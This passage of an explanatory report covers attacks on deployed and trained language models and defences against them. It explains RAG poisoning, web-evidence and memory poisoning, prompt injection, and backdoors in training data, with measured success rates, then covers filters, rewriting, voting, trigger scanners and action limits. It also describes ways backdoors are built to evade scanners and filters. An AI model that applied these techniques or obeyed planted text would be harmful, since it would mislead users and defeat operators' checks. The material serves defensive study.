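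| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 | What the researchers achieved | Worked with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Accuracy loss | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Accuracy loss, theft of weights, control of the host computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host computer | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes, control of the host computer | Yes |

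With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Three can make the error correction accept wrong data. When it detects two, the card stops all running programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and the researchers used that interval to take control. Preparation took about four days and the attack under two minutes. An attacker who only wants to stop the victim's work can crash the card about once an hour. The researchers did not measure the flips' effect on accuracy, but GPUBreach used the same kind of access to destroy a model's accuracy.

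GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer cards the researchers tried, or on the HBM memory common in data-centre processors. The researchers think differences in the built-in protection may be responsible, and they do not rule out future attacks on those cards. The insurer's risk depends largely on who else can run programs on its card. A stranger could do so on a shared rented card. An attacker would first need an account on the insurer's own machine, but the 2026 attacks turned an ordinary user's account into an administrator's.

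## How a system in use is manipulated through what it reads

Poisoned data and altered files change a model before its users see it. An attacker can also manipulate a finished model by changing what it reads. In the formula output = f(x; θ), the attacker changes the input x and leaves the weights θ alone. For an image classifier, x is a picture. For the insurer's assistant, x includes the insurer's instructions, the claims handler's question, passages fetched from a document store, and perhaps notes saved from earlier conversations. These parts are written by different people, some of whom the insurer has never met.

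### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often so slightly that a person doesn't notice. Patel (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI*, shows the standard illustration, in which two pictures both look like a panda to a person but a classifier labels the second one a gibbon.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a simple way of computing such changes in 2014, the fast gradient sign method:

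x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising each number in the input would raise or lower the model's error. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, and ε is the small step size. Every number therefore changes by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights to reduce the error.

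Tiny changes to a picture can change how a model classifies it because their effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a total above zero means "panda". The attacker moves each value by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, although each value has changed by only about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

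Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If each value moved by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundred times less than when the changes are chosen to add up. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a deliberately altered one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the small effects to add up.

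The formula requires access to the weights. An attacker without them can submit many slightly different inputs and watch how the answers change, or train a copy and attack that, as Microsoft's red team did. Patel also describes altered images that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, and voice commands that researchers in Bochum hid in recordings of birdsong. Other researchers got past spam filters and a fake-news detector by replacing words with synonyms. In 2019 Patel knew of no such attacks outside research.

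An attacker cannot alter text in invisible steps of 0.01, because the smallest possible change is a whole character. But an attack on a language model may need no calculation, only a false statement or an order written in ordinary prose.

### Found, then believed

An assistant with retrieval uses a smaller model, called a retriever, to turn each text in its store into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The retriever does the same with the user's question and picks the few texts, often five, whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model then receives those texts along with the question and writes its answer from them.

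In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to pick it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. The size of the store hardly affects either. Suppose the insurer's store holds a million documents, of which twenty concern water damage. For a question about water damage, a planted text only has to be closer to the question than the fifth closest of those twenty. Another million documents about car accidents would not make that harder. Similarly, clean data helped the spam filter only when it concerned the same word.

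Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts. One part resembled the question so that the retriever would pick the text, and the other argued for a false answer in about 30 words. In their black-box setting, the attacker could not see the store, the retriever or the language model. They planted five texts for each question and tested 100 questions from each of three public collections. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

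| Collection | Texts in the store | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

They then tested the two conditions separately. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question reached the model every time but carried no false claim, and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Texts with only the false claim succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them. Results with a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages were about the same as with the smaller ones. An agent that could search several times before answering was harder to mislead, and the attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three collections.

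The design favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read nothing else. When the researchers had the system retrieve more texts than the attacker had planted, genuine ones filled the remaining places and the attack's success rate fell.

More recent work has focused on a single planted text. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack on 100 HotpotQA questions with Meta's Llama-3-8B. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, and with five it appeared in 96. A model with 70 billion parameters did little better, giving the attacker's answer in 57 and 95 replies.

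These counts include any reply that contains the attacker's answer, even one that mentions it only to reject it. The false answer also appeared in 17 of Llama-3-8B's replies before any passage had been planted. Dahal and Xiong had another language model judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer. In the one-passage test, it classed 35 of the 100 replies as endorsements and left 9 undecided. In a check against human reviewers, its judgments matched theirs in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict. About a third is therefore probably a better estimate than 60% of how often one passage led this model to endorse the false answer, which is still a high rate for a single paragraph in a store of millions.

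Planting more than one passage mainly helps the attacker fill the available places. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, the attacker's answer appeared in 92 replies. When the researchers kept only one planted passage at a time, at least one was enough to produce the attacker's answer in 91 of those cases. Dahal and Xiong also tried passages meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine document. Such passages would be harder for a reviewer to recognise as false. They worked on 27 of 311 questions, and in 17 of the 27 the planted passage was enough alone.

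Two other papers limit the attacker to one text per question from the start. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better results than earlier attacks under that limit. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares several attacks and finds that the texts the retriever ranked highest were often not the ones that misled the model most. A text must be retrieved to have any effect, but once it is, its content seems to matter more than its rank. The comparison is based on single runs, and the paper does not claim statistical significance.

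### Planting text where a search will find it

In these experiments the attacker knew the exact question. On the open web, an attacker has to guess what people will ask, and assistants that do research for a user make this harder by writing their own search queries. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this a retrieval barrier for anyone who publishes a single page and hopes an agent will read it.

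An attacker can get around the barrier by adding text to a page that agents already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measures a page's recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. If an agent retrieves the same forum thread for 12 of 40 questions about a topic, the thread's recurrence is 0.3, and one comment there might reach 12 answers. Recurrence doesn't measure whether the comment affects those answers, since the system may cut the page off before the comment or cite the page without repeating the claim. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) explains that forums and review sites suit this attack because search engines rank their pages by the website's reputation, even though anyone can write the text on them.

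Companies have a commercial motive to manipulate what chatbots read, because people now ask chatbots what to buy. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

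Bi and colleagues built a controlled version of this test. They mixed 770 pages promoting invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages, and had ten agents answer 120 product questions by searching the collection and opening pages. They compared three versions with the same false claims and the same number of fake pages, changing only the presentation. In the first, the pages simply made the claim. In the second, they put it in something like a buying guide, and in the third they presented it with ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to confirm it.

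The agents became worse at recognising false evidence as it looked better supported. Agents that could search and open pages were less likely to recommend an invented brand than agents given all the material at once, but they were no better at recognising the evidence as false. An agent may therefore avoid a fake product without noticing that anything was fake, perhaps because it found better-documented alternatives. Agents told to be cautious checked claims more often, but the checks seldom led them to drop a brand they had already accepted.

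### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many assistants now save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and add them to later conversations. An attacker can insert a sentence into these notes, which researchers call memory poisoning. The sentence becomes part of the assistant's input whenever it uses the notes, so the attacker's text does not have to appear in the search results each time. The sentence also looks like something the user asked for.

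Microsoft (2026) found companies manipulating AI assistants to promote themselves. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page by opening the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If one of the insurer's claims handlers clicked such a button on a roofing firm's website and asked the assistant for a roofer weeks later, the firm's instruction could influence the answer.

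Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found at least 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free tools create the buttons, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to get more mentions in assistants' answers.

The researchers counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the sentence. They found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour in its own assistant. The number of companies involved is probably higher than 31, because the researchers counted from email and so missed buttons that people saw only on websites.

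Most assistants let users view and delete saved notes, so users can easily undo this kind of poisoning once they notice it. However, they have little reason to look, because a biased recommendation reads like any other. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant has stored a website as authoritative, it may give comments that strangers post there the same weight as the site's own content.

### Instructions and data in one stream

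Unlike false evidence, which misleads a model about facts, prompt injection gives it orders, like the instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application.

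His title refers to the comparison that Vassilev and colleagues drew with SQL injection, which works because a web program joins the visitor's text to its own command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program first sends the command with placeholders, and the database interprets it. The visitor's text is sent separately to fill the placeholders, so it cannot change the command.

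A language model has no equivalent stage at which it fixes the meaning of the instructions before it sees the data. It receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can make an attack less likely to work by putting markers around the claimant's letter or by training the model to give the insurer's instructions priority. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training changes probabilities without forbidding anything. David C therefore thinks programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a complete fix exists.

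He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. A claimant can't change the insurer's records, but if the assistant can, and it reads the claimant's letter, the claimant might be able to change them through the assistant. The possible damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, so designers limit an agent's permissions as well as trying to keep malicious text out.

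This view could prove too pessimistic if developers find a way to build the separation into the model itself. Even then, a system that ignored every order in the letters it read would still have to decide whether to believe a letter that lies about the date of a flood. Zou and colleagues tested both orders and false evidence in the same experiment. Texts that ordered the model to give the false answer succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions in the three collections, while texts that argued for it succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91%. The orders did worse partly because the retriever found fewer of them in two of the collections. The models date from 2023, so these figures don't show how often today's assistants obey such orders.

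### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts that it allows. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
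| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A model that resists 99% of attempts would seem safe enough against a person who sends the insurer one letter, but it would probably fail at least once against someone who can send a hundred.

Attempts are rarely independent. A model that refuses an instruction once will often refuse the same wording again, so plain repetition gains less than the formula implies. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the rare trigger produced far fewer hits over 32 tries than independent attempts would have. But an attacker can also change the wording after each failure, and attackers who adapt do better than fixed tests suggest. A developer's figure for a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as the success rate for an attacker who doesn't learn.

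The number of attempts also depends on the setting. A user who types directly into a chatbot can see each answer and try again within seconds, while someone who hides an instruction in a letter may never find out whether it worked. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so operators who log failed actions may notice the early attempts.

### Compared with poisoned training data

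| Route | Who can try it | When it takes effect | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text a developer may collect | After the developer trains and releases a model | Further training, if it works, or replacing the model |
| Planted document | Anyone who can write to a source that the system searches | When the system next retrieves it | Deleting or blocking the document |
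| Planted memory | Anyone who can get a user to open a prepared link or document | In later conversations | Deleting the saved note |
| Hidden instruction | Anyone whose text the system reads | While the system is reading it | Removing the text, but actions already taken remain |

An attacker who wants to mislead an assistant about a product or a person will usually find it easier to plant text that the assistant retrieves than to poison its training data. Graf and colleagues found that few planted comments get through a developer's filters, and the attacker then has to wait for the developer to train a model. A comment on a thread that agents already read can work the same day, and the attacker can check the result by asking the assistant. Poisoning training data suits an attacker who needs the behaviour to last, or to appear when the system retrieves nothing.

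The attacks also differ in how many people they reach. A poisoned model carries its backdoor into every product built on it. A planted document affects people who ask about its subject, and a planted memory normally affects one user.

Dahal and Xiong tested how completely removing planted passages undoes an attack. On the Natural Questions dataset, five planted passages had introduced the attacker's answer into 90 replies that had not contained it. When they removed the passages and asked again, the attacker's answer disappeared from 87 of those replies. Removal requires no retraining, but the operator has to find the planted document first, and an attacker who can still write to the source can plant another.

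Deletion can also come too late. If the assistant has saved the false statement as a note, the note remains after the web page is deleted. If an agent has already sent an email or paid a claim, deleting the letter won't undo either. If the insurer later retrains its model on logged conversations, answers based on a planted document can become training data, and deleting the document won't remove what the model has learned from them.

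## Finding and limiting poison and backdoors

Because nobody can simply delete a backdoor from a model's weights, developers try to remove poison before training, train in ways that limit its influence, and test the finished model. They can also restrict what the system can do in case these defenses fail.

### Filtering the corpus

The most direct defence is a filter that scores every document and discards the suspicious ones. Its recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. If an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into a corpus, a filter with 99% recall misses 250. That many were enough to make every model Souly and colleagues trained produce gibberish.

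Their attacks failed with 100 documents. If a developer treats 100 as harmless, the filter needs

recall = 1 − 100 / (number of documents planted)

To leave only 100 poisoned documents in the training data, a filter has to catch 90% of them if an attacker plants 1,000, 99.6% if 25,000 and 99.99% if a million. These percentages don't depend on the size of the corpus, because extra clean text hardly changes the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

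A weaker filter is still useful, because a filter with 99% recall forces the attacker to plant a hundred times as much poison. That raises the number of pages the attacker must try from about 190,000 to about 19 million, by Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections.

False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in most security work. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand in a corpus of a billion. The developer loses a million clean documents to remove 24,750 poisoned ones, so only about one discarded document in forty was poisoned. But the loss is only a thousandth of the corpus, and nobody has to review the discarded documents. The developer can therefore set the filter to flag documents on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't remove most of the text on some subject or in some dialect.

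Deciding what the filter should look for is harder. A filter can catch rare strings of characters by flagging text to which a language model assigns very low probability. But the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary technical prose with an ordinary-looking file path. Those documents did share the attacker's web address, which the model had to learn exactly. A developer could search for unfamiliar addresses that recur across many unrelated documents, though genuine installation guides repeat addresses too. Hu and colleagues did not test this kind of filter. They suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, though the developer would lose a lot of informal writing.

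Some poison may be impossible to filter out of training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) based an attack on the effect described earlier, in which a model picks up traits from lists of numbers that another model wrote. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how they placed the poison cannot filter it out. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried stopped the attack, and they could use it to plant behaviour that a password triggers. The attack is most relevant to developers who fine-tune on data generated by another model, since the trait comes from that model. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as checking the data.

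### Poison that stands out inside the model

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing an answer. If a backdoor makes the network treat triggered examples differently, their representations may lie apart from the others even when the examples look normal to a person. The spectral signatures method, which Tran and colleagues published in 2018, tests for this separation.

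The developer first trains a model on the suspect data. For all the examples with one label, the developer then calculates the average representation μ and the direction v along which the representations vary most. Each example i, with representation h_i, gets a score:

score = ((h_i − μ) · v)²

The score is high for examples that lie far from the average along that direction. The developer discards the highest-scoring ones and trains again.

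The method works only if the poison causes the largest variation. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 4 in the direction where they differ most, and a variance of 1 in the direction that separates them from the poison. The poisoned examples lie 10 units away. If they make up a share ε of the examples with that label, they add ε × (1 − ε) × 10² to the variance in their direction. At 5%, the total is 1 + 4.75 = 5.75, which is more than 4, so v points towards the poison and the developer can use the scores to find it. At 1%, the total is only 1.99, so v follows an ordinary difference between clean examples and the developer discards the wrong ones.

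This is a serious limit for language models. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If poisoned examples made up the same share of a dataset, they would have to lie nearly 1,400 units away to stand out in this calculation. A pretraining corpus also has no labels to group it by, and training a large model twice is expensive. The method suits classifiers and perhaps small fine-tuning sets, where an attacker may need to poison several per cent of a category.

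An attacker can also defeat this method by writing poison whose representations resemble those of ordinary data. The insurer downloaded its model without the original training data, so it can't use the method to check that data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) gives this dependence on the poisoned training set as a reason for developing a different approach.

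### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the training examples instead of choosing which to discard. Rewording will probably remove a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, and the model may also remove the harmful content attached to it.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. They gave a rewriter each training example, three similar examples from a collection of harmless text, and an instruction to rephrase the training example safely. They tested five kinds of backdoor on four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using training sets of 800 examples, half of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful when the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger.

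| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training method | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
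| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | In use | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

The times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on the largest model. Rewriting with examples added 38.5% to the total time. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction set this way, none of the four models fine-tuned on it lost average performance on seven standard benchmarks.

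An attack success rate of 30.7% is still high, but part of it may not come from the backdoor, since two of the four models complied with 20% to 27% of harmful requests on a separate test before any poisoning. The experiment was also harsher than most real attacks, because an outsider would rarely control half of a training set. But a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. If rewriting had neutralised 90% of the 400 poisoned examples, 40 would have remained, not far below the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in a different fine-tuning experiment. Halloran and Bhatt did not test the defence against smaller amounts of poison.

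Another test used poison without a trigger, which weakens a model's refusals in general. With 100 harmful examples among 5,000, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting with examples reduced the compliance rate to between 26% and 35%. Plain paraphrasing left it between 57% and 73%, and had no effect on two of the models. A rewriter that only changes the wording can leave a harmful instruction intact.

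Halloran and Bhatt offer a proof that the harmless examples help. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the rewritten text is harmless, with examples = odds without them × R

where R compares how likely those examples are if the text is harmless with how likely they are if it is malicious. They take R to be above 1 because the examples come from a harmless collection, and the odds then rise. The proof treats the rewriter as an ideal reasoner and puts no figure on the improvement, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

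They did not test pretraining data. Their rewriter processed 800 examples in 1.13 minutes and wrote at most 256 tokens for each, which is at most about 3,000 tokens a second. At that rate, rewriting the 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a very large model would take at least 115 years on one graphics card, or about six weeks on a thousand, which a large developer could afford.

Rewriting is meant to preserve meaning, so it does much less against poison that is harmful because of its meaning. About two thirds of planted claims survived Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing. The Phantom Transfer attack also survived when another model paraphrased every example. Halloran and Bhatt did not test their own method against it.

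### Guarantees by vote

None of these methods guarantees anything about an attack that the developer has not foreseen, but voting can. In their survey of multi-modal models, Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on voting by Levine and Feizi among the defences that act during training.

A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many slices, say 1,000, based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, and the 1,000 models vote on every answer. An example that an attacker adds falls into one slice, so it affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

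Suppose the insurer uses this for a fraud classifier, and a claim gets 620 votes for "fraud" and 380 for "genuine". The gap is 240, and each vote that switches narrows it by two. After 119 switches the count is 501 to 499, and after 120 it is a tie at 500 each. If ties count as "fraud", no 120 added examples can change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, with a votes for the winner and b for the runner-up,

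number of added examples the answer can withstand = (a − b) / 2, rounded down

provided that ties go to the winner. If the attacker alters an existing example instead of adding one, the change can count twice, because the new text may fall into a different slice.

The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the trigger or on assumptions about the attacker's skill. The method reduces accuracy, however, because each model learns from a thousandth of the data. That loss may be acceptable for a simple classifier with plenty of examples. When the models disagree a lot, the margin is small and the guarantee is weaker.

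The drawbacks are much greater for a large language model. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens. A thousandth of that is 260 million tokens, enough for a model of only 13 million parameters at the same ratio of text to size. Such a model would be useless as an assistant, and the insurer would have to run 1,000 of them for every reply. Voting also needs a short list of possible answers. Two good letters to a claimant will rarely have the same wording, so the models would have to vote on each token in turn.

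The guarantee would also be small, since an attacker who can plant 250 documents exceeds its limit of 120. In practice the vote would probably do better than the guarantee, because 250 documents scattered over 1,000 slices would leave most models with none and the rest with one or two. But an attacker who knew the assignment rule could concentrate the poison in just over 120 slices, and one who can publish thousands of pages, as the Pravda network does, could reach every slice.

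### Scanning a finished model

The insurer has the weights of its downloaded model but not the training data, and doesn't know whether the model has a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) designed a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They based it on the observations that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that they process a trigger differently from ordinary text.

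The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing its poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. It then groups the outputs and picks out the fragments that recur. In the third step it places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three signs:

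score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention here measures how much the model draws on the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, which is unusually little for a trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Divergence compares the output with what the model would normally write, and its term is low when the two differ sharply. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. A low total is suspicious, so the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

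The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal on a model hub. If 20 of 100,000 models had backdoors and the scanner caught 88% of them, it would find about 18. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 clean models. False alarms are easy to check, because the scanner returns a candidate trigger that a reviewer can test.

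Defenders can often set off a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though another family of models responded less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could set off the planted behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

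The scanner missed five fixed-sentence backdoors because it failed to isolate their triggers from the leaked text or to rank them among the top ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet. The scanner is also weaker when the planted behaviour varies from one answer to the next, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

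The researchers assumed that fine-tuning had planted every backdoor, and the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. The last step depends on a measure suited to the backdoor's behaviour. For insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws. A tester who doesn't think to check for insecure code could miss such a backdoor even after the scanner had found its trigger.

### Scanners compared, and what they miss

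Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models. BAIT, which works backwards from the attacker's fixed output, detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three families of models and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan detected between 0% and 67%, depending on the family, even though the researchers gave it the exact planted behaviour. Both did worse than their developers had reported. The researchers make a competing tool, so their comparison needs some caution, but the drop also suggests that scanners do best on the kinds of backdoor their developers tested them on. BAIT's own evaluation, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), covered 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and all the triggers and targets were random sentences.

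In a method that doesn't depend on memorised poison, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then gave both models a wide range of new prompts and looked for differences in their internal activity.

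Researchers tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts each. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, although those prompts showed no obsession and did not set off the backdoor. In all eight models, prompts related to the trigger ranked higher than they would by chance. An auditor could then investigate the top few topics.

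The method has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because it always ranks some topic first, even in a clean model. It needs a clean model similar enough to the suspect one. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. The method works poorly on triggers that are arbitrary strings, which have no related topics. When the researchers looked for memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models, as the Microsoft scanner does, they found only weak signs, so the two methods may catch different backdoors.

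They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. In the strongest version of one attack, the Harry Potter group fell to rank 86, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. This result is encouraging, though it comes from one backdoor and one way of evading the test.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to calculate a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker had trained the model with the test in mind, this fell to 0 of 16. In the eight models where the attacker had filled the unused layers with noise, the backdoor still worked every time. A detection rate measured on attackers who don't know about the test is therefore a poor guide to how well it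 detects backdoors from attackers who do.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the circumstance that set off a backdoor, such as a particular year, when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in simple test cases but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, which would help only if the model can do so reliably.

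An operator can instead watch for signs that a backdoor is becoming active. Researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, even when their training examples contained no hint of the trigger. Researchers had backdoored these models on purpose, and Halloran and Bhatt cite later work by Yan and colleagues that found such detection brittle and strongly dependent on the share of poisoned data.

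If a scan does find a backdoor, the developer can try to train it out. This can work when the developer knows what to correct, as Souly and colleagues showed with training examples against the German-switching behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, could make a backdoor harder to detect. The insurer would replace a bad model instead of repairing it, but a clean scan wouldn't guarantee that the replacement has no backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some are undetectable.

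### Limits at the point of action

An agent with a backdoor does harm only when it acts. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring those actions more practical than relying on clean data, because the agent must eventually issue a particular command, whatever the trigger. The operator can limit the agent in several ways without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. Isolation, or sandboxing, means running its commands on a separate system that can't reach the rest of the network. With an allow-list, the agent can use only approved commands or addresses. The operator can also require a person to approve risky actions, or have a second program screen each command before it runs.

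If Hu and colleagues' agents had run on a system that could reach only approved addresses, they could not have downloaded the attacker's script, even though the trigger would still have activated the backdoor.

Limits can also cap a loss in advance. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant pay claims of up to £200 without approval, and at most 50 a day. A backdoor that misuses this permission can cost the insurer at most £10,000 a day until somebody notices. The same cap applies to hidden instructions in a claimant's letter. It holds only if the payment system enforces the limits, because the model might ignore an instruction in its system prompt.

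Screening is weaker than a fixed limit because it can miss malicious commands. Hu and colleagues' largest agent issued the attacker's command in about half of single tries with the everyday trigger. If a screening program missed 1% of such commands, about 0.5% of triggered tries would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries would be about 40%. Screening is still useful alongside isolation, particularly if the operator investigates the first blocked command instead of letting the agent continue.

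Each limit makes an agent less useful. An agent without internet access can't install a missing library or check current documentation, and an allow-list blocks legitimate new tasks until somebody updates it. A low payment limit sends more claims to staff. Hu and colleagues recommend these limits without measuring their drawbacks, which vary greatly with the task.

Delays from human approval can add up quickly. If an agent issues 200 commands a day, 10% of them need approval, and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes only ten minutes. But if the agent has to stop each time and the person takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent spends five hours a day waiting. Requiring approval for everything would also teach staff to approve without reading. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting records or running code from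 a new source, and to let the agent continue with other work in the meantime.

These limits do little when the harm is in the model's answer rather than its actions. A model that inserts a security flaw into requested code, or gives a false summary of a claim, uses only the permissions it needs for its job. Hu and colleagues regard backdoored code generation as a particular concern and leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant this behavior as durably as it can plant a fixed command. The insurer would have to check the work itself, which reduces the savings from automating it.

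### Which defence works against which attack

The table covers language models. "Measured" means researchers have tested the pair and found a clear benefit, which may be partial or confined to small models. "Plausible" means the defence should help, but the studies described here did not measure its benefit. "Ineffective" means researchers tested the defence and found little benefit, or the defence does not act on what the attacker changes.

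| Defence | Backdoor set off by a fixed phrase | Backdoor set off by a topic or ordinary text | False or biased claims without a trigger | Backdoored model from a hub | Hidden instructions read in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Spectral signatures | Plausible, for fine-tuning data | Ineffective if the poison resembles clean data | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
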